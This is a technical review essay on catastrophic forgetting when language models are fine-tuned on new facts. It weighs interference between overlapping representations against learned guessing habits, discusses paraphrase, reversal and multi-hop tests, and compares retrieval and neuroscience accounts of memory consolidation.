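Kaplan and colleagues explain this ranking with a simplified model of memory. Every subject $x$, such as Milan, has a key $k_x$, the vector that represents it inside the network. Every answer $y$, such as Italy, has a vector $u_y$. A single matrix $W$ stores all the facts by adding up the products of answers and keys, and it gives each possible answer a score:

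$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\,k_x^{\top}, \qquad s_y(x) = u_y^{\top} W k_x.$$

Here $f(x)$ is the stored answer for $x$. The memory returns whichever answer scores highest. Real keys overlap, so reading out one fact also picks up a little of the others. This interference would disappear if all keys were at right angles to one another.

Now train this memory on a new fact with subject $x_j$ and answer $a_j$. The slope of the usual fine-tuning loss with respect to the score of answer $y$ is the probability $p_y$ that the memory now gives to $y$, minus 1 if $y$ is the right answer. Multiplying by $u_y k_{x_j}^{\top}$, the rate at which that score changes with $W$, and adding up over all the answers gives the slope with respect to $W$. One training step with learning rate $\eta$ moves $W$ the opposite way:

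$$\Delta W_j = \eta\,(u_{a_j} - \bar u_j)\,k_{x_j}^{\top}, \qquad \bar u_j = \sum_y p_y\,u_y.$$

The change is a rank-one matrix, meaning one column vector times one row vector. The column holds the right answer minus the average of the answers the memory currently expects, and the row is the new subject's key. To find the effect on an old subject $x_h$, read out the change with the old key:

$$u_y^{\top}\,\Delta W_j\,k_{x_h} = \eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_{a_j} - \bar u_j\rangle \cdot \langle k_{x_j},\, k_{x_h}\rangle.$$

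The angle brackets stand for the dot product. The left factor depends on the answers and sets the size and direction of the push. The right factor is the overlap between the two keys, which determines how much of the push reaches the old fact. For keys of length 1, the overlap is their cosine similarity.

Suppose a memory stores only the fact that Milan is in Italy, and its only possible answers are Italy and Greece. Let $u_{\text{Italy}} = (1, 0)$ and $u_{\text{Greece}} = (0, 1)$, and let every key have length 1. Milan then scores 1 for Italy and 0 for Greece. We now train the memory for one step on the fact that Bergadena is in Greece, using an unrealistically large learning rate of 1. Let the overlap between Bergadena and Milan be 0.8.

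1. Because of the overlap, Bergadena starts with a score of 0.8 for Italy and 0 for Greece. These scores correspond to probabilities of 0.69 and 0.31.
2. The right answer minus the expected one is $(0, 1) - (0.69, 0.31) = (-0.69, 0.69)$.
3. Bergadena's overlap with itself is 1, so its scores become 0.11 for Italy and 0.69 for Greece. The memory has learned the new fact.
4. Milan's scores move by $0.69 \times 0.8 = 0.55$, to 0.45 for Italy and 0.55 for Greece. The memory now puts Milan in Greece.

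If the identifier's overlap with Milan is 0.1, the same step starts from probabilities of about 0.52 and 0.48, and the identifier ends with a higher score for Greece, as it should. Milan's scores move by only 0.05, so its score for Italy is still higher than its score for Greece, at 0.95 to 0.05.

The weight changes for Bergadena and the identifier are similar in size, 0.98 and 0.74, but the Bergadena change shifts Milan's scores more than ten times as much. A penalty on the size of weight changes would therefore treat the two almost the same, while a penalty on changes in output could distinguish them if it were applied to questions about places that the model represents much like Milan.

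With many new facts, the pushes partly cancel because they favour different countries. What remains behaves like a random walk, whose typical distance grows with the square root of the number of steps. Kaplan and colleagues arrive at an approximate rule in which the chance of forgetting an old fact depends on a single ratio, $r_h$:

$$r_h = \frac{m_h}{\eta}\sqrt{\frac{d}{S_h}}, \qquad S_h = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \langle k_{x_j}, k_{x_h}\rangle^2.$$

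$M$ is the number of new facts, and $d$ is the number of dimensions in a key. The margin $m_h$ is the gap between the right answer's score and the highest wrong answer's score before fine-tuning. The memory is more likely to lose the fact when the ratio is smaller, which happens with more new facts, greater overlap or a smaller margin.

The part about the lead fits other results from the same study. When Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned on real facts, accuracy fell by about 13 points on facts the model had consistently known. It fell by about 21 points, from 64% to 43%, on facts the model had got right under only some prompts. Those less secure facts presumably started with smaller leads. This is mild support, because other explanations would also predict more damage to fragile facts.

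### Testing the formula with the measured similarities

Given the measured similarities, the formula predicts more forgetting from a million identifiers than from 10,000 recombined names. For the names, which have an average cosine of 0.71, $S_h$ is roughly $10{,}000 \times 0.71^2$, or about 5,000. For the identifiers, which have an average of 0.45, it is roughly $1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.45^2$, or about 200,000. The experiments found the reverse, a loss of about 4 points from the identifiers and 10.3 from the names.

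Rounding cannot explain this. A cosine is at most 1, so the sum over 10,000 names cannot exceed 10,000. For the order to be right, the typical overlap for identifiers would have to be less than a tenth of that for names, but the measured figure is nearly two thirds.

Kaplan and colleagues call their account qualitative and base it on the ranking of the four kinds of name at 10,000 facts each. That ranking still holds. Comparing different numbers of facts is riskier, partly because the derivation assumes that every new fact has a different answer. With about 200 countries, each answer appears around 50 times among 10,000 facts and 5,000 times among a million. The researchers acknowledge that their data break this assumption and that repeated answers change the constant in the formula. But they also use the formula to explain why a million identifiers do so little harm, which requires an overlap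 much closer to zero than 0.45.

A raw cosine reflects everything that two vectors have in common, including features shared by any string in the same position in a question about location. Such features may do little damage. A push along a direction common to all places affects every place alike, and because the new facts were spread evenly over the countries, those pushes would largely cancel. The known facts in the training data would also help correct whatever was left.

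Suppose this common part contributes 0.44 to every cosine. Removing it and rescaling the vectors leaves an overlap of $(0.71 - 0.44)/(1 - 0.44) = 0.48$ for names and $(0.45 - 0.44)/(1 - 0.44) = 0.02$ for identifiers. The sums are then in the right order, at about 2,300 for 10,000 names and 300 for a million identifiers. But if the common part is 0.40, they become about 2,700 and 6,900, and the order is wrong again. The formula holds only if nearly all of the identifiers' similarity to cities comes from the harmless common part. That is possible, but someone would have to measure it.

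The choice of vectors to compare also matters. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) analyses how training on one example changes a model's output on another. In that analysis, the relevant similarity is between the examples' gradients, the directions in which each would move the weights. Two names can have similar activations at one layer but gradients that change different weights. Measuring the overlap of gradients for real cities, recombined names and identifiers would therefore test the interference account more directly than the cosines at any one layer.

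### Old places move inside the model

Kaplan and colleagues also looked for signs of interference during training by tracking the vectors for known places at layer 14, the middle of the network, while the model learned 10,000 invented places. During the first pass through the data, these vectors drifted by about 5%, whether the invented places had name-like keys or identifiers. The drift then stopped with identifiers but continued to about 11% with name-like keys. When the researchers added self-distillation, a penalty on output change, to the training on name-like places, the drift again stopped near 5%.

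The first 5% therefore seems to come from learning the format of the task, and it does little harm. The rest appears only when new names resemble old ones and nothing constrains the model's outputs. The representations of known places also shifted relative to one another. The cosine similarity between pairs of them changed by about 0.07 on average under ordinary training and 0.02 under self-distillation.

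The drift fits the general idea of interference better than it fits the formula. The derivation treats the keys as fixed and puts all the change in the store, but in these measurements the keys themselves moved. A moved key could cause forgetting even if the store were undamaged, because the key for Milan would no longer quite match the one its facts were stored under. On average, the vectors for known places also moved away from those for new places, and the cosine similarity between them fell by about 0.09. This suggests that fine-tuning displaced the old names while separating them from the new ones. Restoring the original vectors for known places in the fine-tuned model, and checking whether the right answers came back, would show how much of the forgetting comes from the moved keys.

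### The case for a learned habit

The strongest evidence for the habit explanation comes from *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that a model learns a "blind guess" for questions it cannot answer. This guess is the distribution of answers that gives the lowest loss across the unfamiliar training examples when the model ignores the question.

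To test this, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions with the options A to D. In one version of the training data, the correct answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over the four letters, but the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. The fine-tuned model favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the test questions became less familiar, its predictions approached half B and half C. When a model was trained on unfamiliar questions with evenly spread answers, its predictions approached an even spread instead.

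They found the same pattern with trivia questions that called for a written answer. A model trained on the true answer to every question gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. A model whose training data labelled the unfamiliar questions "I don't know" gave that response instead. A third model was trained on just as many "I don't know" labels, but they were unrelated to familiarity, and the model's refusals were unrelated to familiarity too. For a model to decline unfamiliar questions in particular, the training data had to attach refusals to questions the model could not answer.

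The effect also appeared in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores for its own answers. When a right answer scored +2 and a wrong answer or a refusal scored −3, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. It refused more often when a refusal scored 0.

This is good evidence about what a model does when it lacks a fact, but it doesn't show why a model loses a fact it had. Kang and colleagues' models still answered most familiar questions correctly. A learned habit of guessing can explain forgetting only if fine-tuning makes the model treat Milan as unfamiliar. Interference could do that by weakening the link between Milan and Italy, and the model would then guess the wrong country. In that case, interference and guessing would be two stages of the same failure.

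Gekhman and colleagues provide another argument for a habit. They found that damage spread to kinds of fact missing from training, and attributed this to the model having learned to answer without knowledge. Overlap between names does not readily explain that spread, because the names of towns and of organisations have less in common than Bergadena and Milan. Kaplan and colleagues' experiment with invented places used only one kind of fact, so it could not test whether damage spreads to other kinds.

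Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know". With the original answers, test accuracy fell from 43.0% at peak performance to 38.8% after full training. With the replaced answers, accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer was 61.8% at both points, but the share of questions it answered fell from 58.7% to 55.6%. Its correct answers therefore fell from about 36.3% of all test questions to 34.4%, which is roughly half the loss seen with the original answers. This result does not favour the habit explanation over interference, because a model trained to say "I don't know" learns neither to guess nor to store the new facts.

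Kaplan and colleagues argue that a habit should do equal damage whether the new places have name-like keys or identifiers, because in both cases the model learns to answer the same number of questions without prior knowledge. That holds only if the habit doesn't depend on what the question looks like. Random identifiers are easy to recognise, so a model could learn to supply a country whenever it sees "Loc_" followed by random characters, without changing its answers about Milan. Bergadena has no such marker, so a habit learned from places like it could easily extend to real cities. The graded experiment does not settle this, because each identifier token added to a name also makes the name easier to recognise as artificial.

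The forgetting scores count errors from interference and blind guessing alike, but the wrong answers themselves could help to distinguish the two. If interference is causing the model's errors, it should tend to misplace Milan in the countries of the invented places most similar to it. If the model is guessing blindly, its errors should follow the overall mix of training answers, regardless of which invented names resemble Milan.

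### Damage without a habit

A small network that processes no language can lose old facts when it learns new ones. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a network with one hidden layer to match 8,192 random keys with 30 possible values. They then trained it on new random pairs, and its performance on the old ones fell. The network never had a way to decline a question, so the drop could not have come from losing a habit of admitting ignorance.

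They built this network to explain what they had seen in a small language model, which they had trained from scratch on biographies of 64,000 invented people and then fine-tuned on new people. The model's performance on the original people collapsed within the first few hundred steps, when it had learned almost nothing about the new ones. The collapse was worse when there were more new people. Mixing old biographies into the fine-tuning data helped the model recover later but did not prevent the initial drop.

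The associative-memory formula may explain this timing. How strongly training disturbs old facts depends on the gap between the right answer and the model's prediction, which is widest at the start, when the model is confidently wrong. Zucchet and colleagues' model gave overconfident wrong answers about people who weren't in its training data even before fine-tuning. In Kaplan's and Gekhman's experiments, though, accuracy on old facts first rose and began to fall only as the model learned the new facts. Those models had general pre-training and were also learning to answer in a new format, which could have hidden some early damage, but nobody has shown that this accounts for the difference.

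Fine-tuning on people the model already knew slightly did not cause the rapid collapse. Zucchet and colleagues trained another model on 128,000 people, 8,000 of whom appeared much more often than the rest. The model learned the frequent ones well and got about half of the facts about the others right. Fine-tuning on those others then raised accuracy on them to nearly 70%. A simple habit explanation would predict some harm here, since the model was learning to give many answers it could not yet produce. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that the damage comes from adding new keys to the store, and people already in the store would not need new keys.

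They also found that fine-tuning hardly changed the model's attention to people's names. Dang and colleagues later found that attention to names declined along with accuracy. The two studies used different models and training data, so both findings can be right. But Zucchet and colleagues' one-layer network has no attention mechanism and still loses old facts, so a decline in attention cannot be the only cause.

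Interference does not easily explain the damage in the one-layer network, because its keys are random, like the identifiers that did so little harm in Qwen. The keys are probably too crowded. They have only 64 dimensions, so two random keys typically have a cosine of about ±0.125, and each new write slightly disturbs thousands of old pairs. The network is also nearly full. Storing 8,192 choices among 30 values takes about 40,000 bits, and with 256 hidden units the network has between 24,000 and 33,000 weights, depending on how its output layer is built. It therefore stores 1.2 to 1.7 bits per weight, not far below the 2-bit limit for language models. At such loads, a shortage of space is hard to distinguish from interference, because the shortage takes the form of overlapping keys.

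Crowding could harm a model's ability to tell what it knows, as well as its memory. Zucchet and colleagues' language model was less confident about people it had never seen than about those it had, so its confidence partly reflected what it knew. They suggest that storing more people in the same number of hidden units would push the keys closer together, making unfamiliar names harder to distinguish from familiar ones and shrinking the gap in confidence. They did not test this, but in a related check, gradually increasing the number of people during training made little difference to the model's confidence.

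## Whether the new facts are learned in a usable form

A model can learn to reproduce an answer from its training data without being able to use the fact for anything else. If a constraint protects old facts but limits the model to this kind of learning, it will seem to have no downside to researchers who test only the training questions.

### Four tests of one fact

Suppose the museum's catalogue attributes an invented painting, *The Amber Ferry*, to Vermeer. The museum fine-tunes a model on the first question in the table. The model can already state that Vermeer came from Delft.

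| Test | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trained question | Who painted *The Amber Ferry*? | Vermeer |
| Paraphrase | Whose work is *The Amber Ferry*? | Vermeer |
| Reversal | Which painting of a ferry is by Vermeer? | *The Amber Ferry* |
| Combination | Which city did the painter of *The Amber Ferry* come from? | Delft |

These tests are only roughly in order of difficulty. The combination test uses the fact in the direction the model learned it, so a model may pass that test and fail the reversal test.

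Kaplan and colleagues use the first test. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 94.6% on the facts new to the model, and their self-distillation penalty came within 1.5 points of that. The model had trained on those exact questions, so the figures show that the penalty permits memorisation, but not how the model would do on the other three tests. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, go further by training on paraphrased statements and then asking questions. Several studies from 2026 include combinations.

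### Why one wording is often not enough

In *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to write 910 multiple-choice questions about events in the United States from late 2023, after the tested models' training data ended. They fine-tuned each model on Wikipedia passages about the events, with or without ten paraphrases of each passage. They also tried retrieval, which searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt without changing the model's weights. The table gives accuracy in percent.

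| Model | Before training | Trained on passages | Trained with paraphrases | Retrieval, no training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.1 | 50.4 | 58.8 | 87.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3 | 21.9 | 39.2 | 58.5 |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6 | 51.1 | 56.6 | 87.6 |

Mistral gained about 2 points from training on the passages alone, 11 from training on the passages with paraphrases, and 39 from retrieval. Llama 2 got worse when it trained on a single wording.

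In an earlier part of *Physics of Language Models*, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li explained why wording matters. They trained models on invented biographies, taught them to answer questions about half of the people, and tested them on the other half. Models that had seen each biography in one wording could reproduce the text but answered few of the test questions. Models that had seen several wordings, with the sentences in different orders, answered most of them. With a single wording, a model can attach a person's employer to all the text before it, most of which is missing from a question. When the wording varies, the name is the only reliable cue, so the model attaches the employer to the name and can recall it when a question gives only the name.

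Later methods produce much more varied text. *Synthetic Continued Pretraining* (Yang and colleagues, 2024) has a language model list the people, places and ideas in a document and then write about how they relate. Accuracy on questions about the documents kept rising as the synthetic text grew to several hundred times the length of the originals. In *SPA* (2026), which compares ways of generating such text, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 58.2% of questions about 200 Wikipedia passages after training on five synthetic versions of each passage, and it did better with 27 versions.

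Training on questions can also make a large difference. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen2.5-7B about natural disasters that happened in 2025. After training on the Wikipedia articles themselves, the model answered 9% of new questions with every detail right. After ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers about the articles, it answered 80% that well. The second training set was about five times as long as the articles, so some of the gain may come from training on more text.

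### The reversal problem

Training on "*The Amber Ferry* is by Vermeer" teaches a model to predict "Vermeer" after the title, but not the title after "Vermeer". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) describes how this one-way training signal helps explain why models fail to answer reversed questions. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that when a simplified model is trained on facts stated in only one direction, the right answer to a reversed question scores no higher than the wrong ones.

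Some training methods hide words anywhere in a sentence and have the model fill them in. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found that these methods can fix a model's failure to answer reversed questions, but only if training makes the model predict the entity those questions ask for. Their measurements suggest that the model then stores each direction of the fact separately.

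So the problem persists for ordinary left-to-right training on one direction, and the simplest remedy is to add the other direction to the data. Some of the museum's paraphrases should start with Vermeer and end with the title. If the training data contained only one direction, a failed reversal is also weak evidence about the effect of a constraint, because ordinary fine-tuning would probably fail too.

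### Using a new fact as a step

In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) taught six models 1,000 biomedical or academic facts at a time. The models recalled at least 97% of them. Accuracy was 5% to 18% on questions that required using two of the facts in sequence, but 77% to 98% on questions that asked what two of the facts had in common, such as which protein carries both of two drugs. The models had already learned to give the answer to those questions for each fact separately.

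Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, found the same contrast in a test called MQuAKE, which changes facts that a model already knows, such as a person's citizenship. For the museum, the two kinds of question would look like this:

- Which city did the painter of *The Amber Ferry* come from? The new fact is an intermediate step, and the answer is an old fact about Vermeer.
- Who painted the picture on the museum's poster? If the model already knows that the poster shows *The Amber Ferry*, the answer is the newly learned name itself.

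Fine-tuned models answered 81–89% of the questions that ended in the new answer, but only about 30% of those that used it as an intermediate step. Since 241 of the 300 test questions for Qwen2.5-7B ended in the new answer, its overall score of 71% mostly obscures the low accuracy on intermediate-step questions.

Missing knowledge cannot explain the 30% accuracy. The models recalled at least 97% of the new facts and knew at least 86% of the old facts needed for the second step, so they had both facts for at least 83% of the questions. A fairer target is the models' 51–55% accuracy on the same chains before Shi changed any facts, because they had to answer without writing out intermediate steps, which is hard even with facts from pre-training.

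Shi traced the failure to the phrase that stands for the intermediate answer, such as "the country she is a citizen of". In the middle layers, the model's activations at that phrase need to resemble its activations for "Japan". Fine-tuning trained the model to output "Japan" but did not bring the activations at that phrase any closer to those for "Japan". When Shi replaced them with the activations for "Japan", accuracy on a fill-in-the-blank version rose from 21–28% to 54–55% in Qwen2.5-7B. The model's old knowledge about Japan was intact, but fine-tuning had not connected the new fact to it.

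*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) offers a compatible explanation. In its experiments, models combined facts reliably when the second step resembled combinations seen in training, but failed otherwise. The upper layers had learned to turn the intermediate entity into an answer instead of using it for further reasoning.

Written reasoning helps because the model can state the intermediate answer and continue from it. In Dai and colleagues' experiments, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on two-step questions from 12% to 39%. It can also lower accuracy when a new fact contradicts an old one. In *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B on deliberately false facts. One version of the model got 89% of combination questions right when it answered directly, but 44% when it reasoned first. In one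 case it recalled the new fact, called it "fictional" and went back to the old one.

*Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) reports that models can later generalise from facts they first learned by rote. A model that scores high on trained questions may therefore have usable knowledge, but the score is poor evidence of it.

### Constrained methods on the harder tests

Dai and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with LoRA, which restricts training to a small low-rank update of the weights. The models memorised all the facts under both methods, so a memorisation test alone would not have shown a difference. But Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 59% of two-step questions correctly after full fine-tuning and 33% after LoRA, and the 3B model showed a similar gap.

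LoRA's constraint may not be the reason it produced less usable knowledge than full fine-tuning. Two Llama models scored about 30% with both methods. The LoRA runs also took around 10 of their 30 passes through the data to memorise the facts, compared with two or three for full fine-tuning, which left fewer passes for developing usable knowledge. Dai and colleagues report no measure of forgetting for either method, so we cannot tell how much forgetting came with the extra usable knowledge from full fine-tuning.

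Gao and colleagues tested models on both new facts and neighbouring old ones. They compared methods including AlphaEdit, which writes facts into selected weights while blocking changes that would disturb a sample of stored knowledge, and MEMIT, a similar editor without that restriction. They also tested self-distillation, in which the model learns from a copy of itself that is given a background story about each new fact. The table shows accuracy, in percent, for Qwen3-32B on the deliberately false facts, without written reasoning. Before training, the model correctly answered 96.5% of the questions about neighbouring old facts.

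| Method | Direct question | Paraphrase | Combination | Neighbouring old facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 93.2 | 65.1 | 12.8 | 75.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 97.6 | 72.0 | 17.6 | 76.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 100 | 100 | 23.7 | 52.7 |
| Self-distillation on direct questions | 99.8 | 99.3 | 36.0 | 61.2 |
| Self-distillation on combination questions | 98.6 | 96.6 | 89.0 | 83.3 |

On the direct question, AlphaEdit appears to learn nearly as much as ordinary fine-tuning, and it keeps 23 points more of the old facts. But its results on the paraphrases indicate that it learned far less. Its restriction is probably not the cause, because MEMIT lacks the restriction and does worse in every column. The cause is more likely the way both editors write facts.

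In tests on combinations and old facts, self-distillation on direct questions did better than ordinary fine-tuning, and it did almost as well on paraphrases. This is hard to explain if self-distillation protects old facts by blocking learning. However, part of the gain may come from the teacher's background story, since the ordinary fine-tuning targets contained only the answers.

The jump from 36% to 89% on combinations is less reliable because Gao and colleagues generated training questions by combining each new fact with related old ones, and some may have resembled the test questions. Shi tried a version of the method with about five such questions per fact. On questions that used the new fact as an intermediate step, Qwen2.5-7B then answered 34% correctly, compared with 30% after ordinary fine-tuning.

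Shi's own method, LEGIBLE, adds two terms to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + w\,(\mathcal{L}_{\text{read}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{read}} = \frac{\lVert h(d) - e(o)\rVert^2}{\lVert e(o)\rVert^2}.$$

Here $h(d)$ is the activation vector at the end of a description $d$, such as "the painter of *The Amber Ferry*", and $e(o)$ is the original model's vector when it reads the answer $o$, "Vermeer", in a neutral sentence. The first added term pulls these two vectors together at one chosen layer. The second, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}$, limits representational change by holding the vectors for descriptions of a few other subjects, such as "the painter of *The Night Watch*", where they were before training. The weight $w$ sets the strength of both terms.

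With LEGIBLE, Qwen2.5-7B answered 71% of the questions that used a new fact as an intermediate step. It kept 66% of old facts of the same kind, compared with 42% under ordinary fine-tuning, and 92% of unrelated facts, compared with 83%. Without $\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}$, it kept less than 39% of old facts of the same kind, the share kept under a rival training method. The constraint therefore accounted for much of the retention, and the model still learned facts it could use. Shi trained a separate update for each changed fact in this experiment, which is much easier than adding a whole catalogue. In a test that added 20 facts at once, LEGIBLE raised accuracy on combinations from 11% to 41%.

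AlphaEdit did better in Shi's experiments than in Gao's. It kept 93–99% of old facts and answered 46–53% of the questions that used a new fact as an intermediate step. But when a question described the new fact's subject without naming it, as in the poster example, accuracy fell to 2–12%. AlphaEdit ties the fact to the subject's name, so the fact is hard to retrieve without the name.

Training a model to use new facts better can also make it forget old ones. Dai and colleagues developed a training method that nearly doubled two-step accuracy in their Qwen models without reducing recall of the new facts. Shi tested the same method on Llama-3-8B and found that the model retained only 7% of unrelated old facts, compared with 65% after ordinary fine-tuning.

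Kaplan and colleagues did not try their penalty on any of the harder tests in their main experiments. Their invented places would make such tests easy to run. A model that has learned that Bergadena is in Greece should be able to name the capital of the country Bergadena is in, and researchers could compare the constrained and unconstrained models on that question.

### Do rewordings reduce the damage?

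Paraphrases could reduce damage by attaching a new fact to the right name, or increase it by making training longer. The evidence is mixed. Ovadia and colleagues also gave their fine-tuned models retrieved passages. Mistral's accuracy with retrieval fell from 87.5% to 81.0% after training on the original passages, and to 83.0% after training with paraphrases. Llama 2's accuracy fell from 58.5% to 32.6% after training on the original passages, and to 52.0% with paraphrases. Paraphrases either reduced the harm to the models' use of retrieved text or made up for it by teaching them more of the answers.

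In Gao and colleagues' table, replacing direct questions with combinations raised accuracy on neighbouring old facts from 61.2% to 83.3%. With realistic new facts, accuracy fell slightly, from 91.7% to 90.4%. The extra questions may mainly help a model confine a false fact to the one subject it concerns.

Models trained on varied text still need protection against forgetting. Lin and colleagues trained models on documents expanded by Active Reading, which generates varied study material from a text. With full fine-tuning and LoRA, the models learned much better from this material than from paraphrases of single facts, but they still forgot more than models trained with a method that updated only a few memory slots. None of these experiments compares plain and reworded training at the same level of usable new knowledge, so they can't separate the effect of variety from that of longer training.

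### When retrieval avoids the trade

Retrieval does not change the model's weights, so it cannot cause this kind of forgetting. It suits a catalogue that changes often and that the museum can search reliably. In the experiment on natural disasters, retrieval gave 91% fully correct answers, compared with 89% for the best fine-tuned model. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed international aid in 2025, the scores were 100% and 98%. But Shenfeld and colleagues always supplied the right article, and a real search system sometimes misses it.

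Questions that draw on several documents are harder to answer this way. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning had the highest overall accuracy on such questions, while further training on plain text helped only marginally. Supervised fine-tuning also teaches the format of the test, so its lead may not come from better knowledge alone.

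A model can also be given the right passage and still answer from memory. *MIRAGE* (2026), which studies multi-step questions, found that models relied too heavily on outdated knowledge when the supplied facts contradicted it. If the museum reattributes a famous painting, retrieval leaves the model's existing knowledge unchanged, including the old attribution.

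## How brains protect old memories, and what the protection costs

Retrieval keeps new facts in a separate store and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Mammals also seem to have two memory stores, but their brains gradually transfer material from one to the other. Consolidation, the stabilising of memories after learning, has inspired several methods for limiting change in neural networks. But most of the evidence on consolidation concerns how well animals and people remember, and much less concerns whether they know what they don't remember.

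### A fast store and a slow one

In the 1950s, a surgeon removed much of the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobes, from both sides of a patient's brain. Afterwards the patient, known as HM, could barely form new memories of facts and events. His memories from the weeks and months before the surgery were also damaged, but older ones seemed intact. *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) reviews many such cases, including some severe ones in which the memory loss reached back 15 years or more.

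Experiments on rats and monkeys found that older memories can survive hippocampal damage better than recent ones. Fading alone would leave older memories weaker, so memories must come to depend over time on something outside the hippocampus. McClelland and colleagues argue that this is the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. Their theory of complementary learning systems has four steps.

1. The hippocampus stores a new experience quickly, in a form that does not disturb what the neocortex already holds.
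2. The hippocampus later reactivates the experience many times, in between other experiences. This is called replay. Recordings from animals support it, as *Rapid runtime learning by curating small datasets of high-quality items* describes: activity patterns from hippocampal cells that respond to particular places recur in sped-up form during rest and sleep.
3. Each replay slightly changes the connections in the neocortex.
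4. Eventually the neocortex can produce the memory without the hippocampus.

The explanation for such a slow route came from artificial networks. McCloskey and Cohen had tested their network on a task that psychologists use with people. Participants learn a list of word pairs, such as locomotive–dishtowel, then a second list that pairs the same first words with new ones, such as locomotive–banana. After mastering the second list, people could still recall more than half of the first. The network lost practically all of the first list before it got anything on the second list right.

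### The penguin experiment

McClelland and colleagues studied the same problem in a network with more organised knowledge. Given a living thing and a relation, such as "canary" and "can", the network had to activate the right properties, in this case grow, move, fly and sing. They trained it on 32 such combinations for eight plants and animals, mixed together and repeated hundreds of times. By the end, the network represented the two birds similarly, and likewise the two fish. This overlap let it infer what a sparrow can do after further training that added only the fact that a sparrow is a bird.

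The researchers then taught the network that a penguin is a bird that can swim but cannot fly. In one run, called focused learning, they trained it on the penguin alone. In the other, called interleaved learning, they added the penguin to the original 32 combinations and kept training on the full set.

Focused learning was much faster, but the network began to assign the penguin's abilities to all the animals and, to a lesser extent, the plants. Its performance fell sharply on the other birds but improved slightly on fish, because fish can do everything a penguin can. With interleaving, the network learned more slowly, even when counting only presentations of the penguin, but it eventually learned the new facts with very little interference. Whenever a penguin example shifted the weights towards predicting that robins can swim, a robin example soon shifted them back, so training could settle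 only on weights that suited both.

Interleaving therefore protected old knowledge without blocking the new, but learning took longer. Another way to reduce interference is to make the network's representations overlap less, but the psychologist Robert French had noted that the network then loses much of its ability to generalise. Overlap lets the network apply what it has learned about robins to sparrows, but it also means that learning about penguins can damage that knowledge.

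A large language model cannot practically rehearse everything it has learned, but it may not need to. In *Integration of new information in memory*, McClelland, McNaughton and Lampinen (2020) analyse networks that learn items organised in a hierarchy. When a new item overlaps only with items in one branch, such as the birds, the network can learn it with less replay overall by concentrating replay on that branch. By analogy, a museum could have its model rehearse the paintings that the model represents most similarly to those in the catalogue.

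Replay has helped artificial systems learn. In Research & Development World, Dharshan Kumaran, who updated the theory in a 2016 review with Demis Hassabis and McClelland, describes networks that learned to play computer games such as Space Invaders. The networks kept recent episodes of play in a memory buffer and mixed them back into training, so no single run of experience dominated. Replay mainly helped them learn one task well, so this is weaker evidence about whether it preserves facts learned long ago.

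### Connections that last

Brains also protect memories at single connections between neurons. Most excitatory connections sit on dendritic spines, tiny protrusions on the receiving cell. In 2009, Guang Yang, Feng Pan and Wen-Biao Gan tracked these spines in mice. According to the review *The Role of Actin Cytoskeleton in Dendritic Spines*, a fraction of the spines that formed during learning lasted for weeks, and the number that lasted correlated with how well the mice performed.

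A correlation like this could arise if good learners simply grow more spines. A later experiment by Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues, described in the same review, is better evidence of cause. The researchers used light to shrink the spines that had grown during training on a motor task. Doing this a day after the training disrupted the skill.

The work on lasting spines inspired elastic weight consolidation, a penalty that holds a network's more important weights near their old values. The biology supports the general idea that a learner can keep an old skill by preserving some connections while others remain free to change, but it is less helpful for choosing which connections to preserve. *Functional synaptic connectivity shapes spine stability in the hippocampus* (2026) describes the factors that make a spine last as only partly understood, so an artificial method needs its own rule for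 deciding which weights matter.

### New facts that fit

The original theory implied that the neocortex always learns new facts slowly. In 2007, Tse and colleagues found an exception, which McClelland (2013) describes in *Incorporating Rapid Neocortical Learning of New Schema-Consistent Information Into Complementary Learning Systems*.

Tse and colleagues taught rats to associate six flavours of food with six places in an arena. A rat tasted a flavour in a start box and then had to find where more of it was buried. The rats improved gradually over 16 training sessions. In a single later session, the researchers replaced two of the pairs with new ones, using new flavours buried close to the old places. The next day, the rats searched mostly in the right new places.

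Two days after that session, the researchers damaged the hippocampus in some of the rats. These rats still remembered the old pairs and the two new ones, but they could not learn further pairs. The neocortex had therefore taken in the new pairs within 48 hours, with no apparent damage to the old ones. In an unfamiliar arena, intact rats learned as slowly as they had at first. Psychologists call an organised body of knowledge, such as the rats' knowledge of the familiar arena, a schema.

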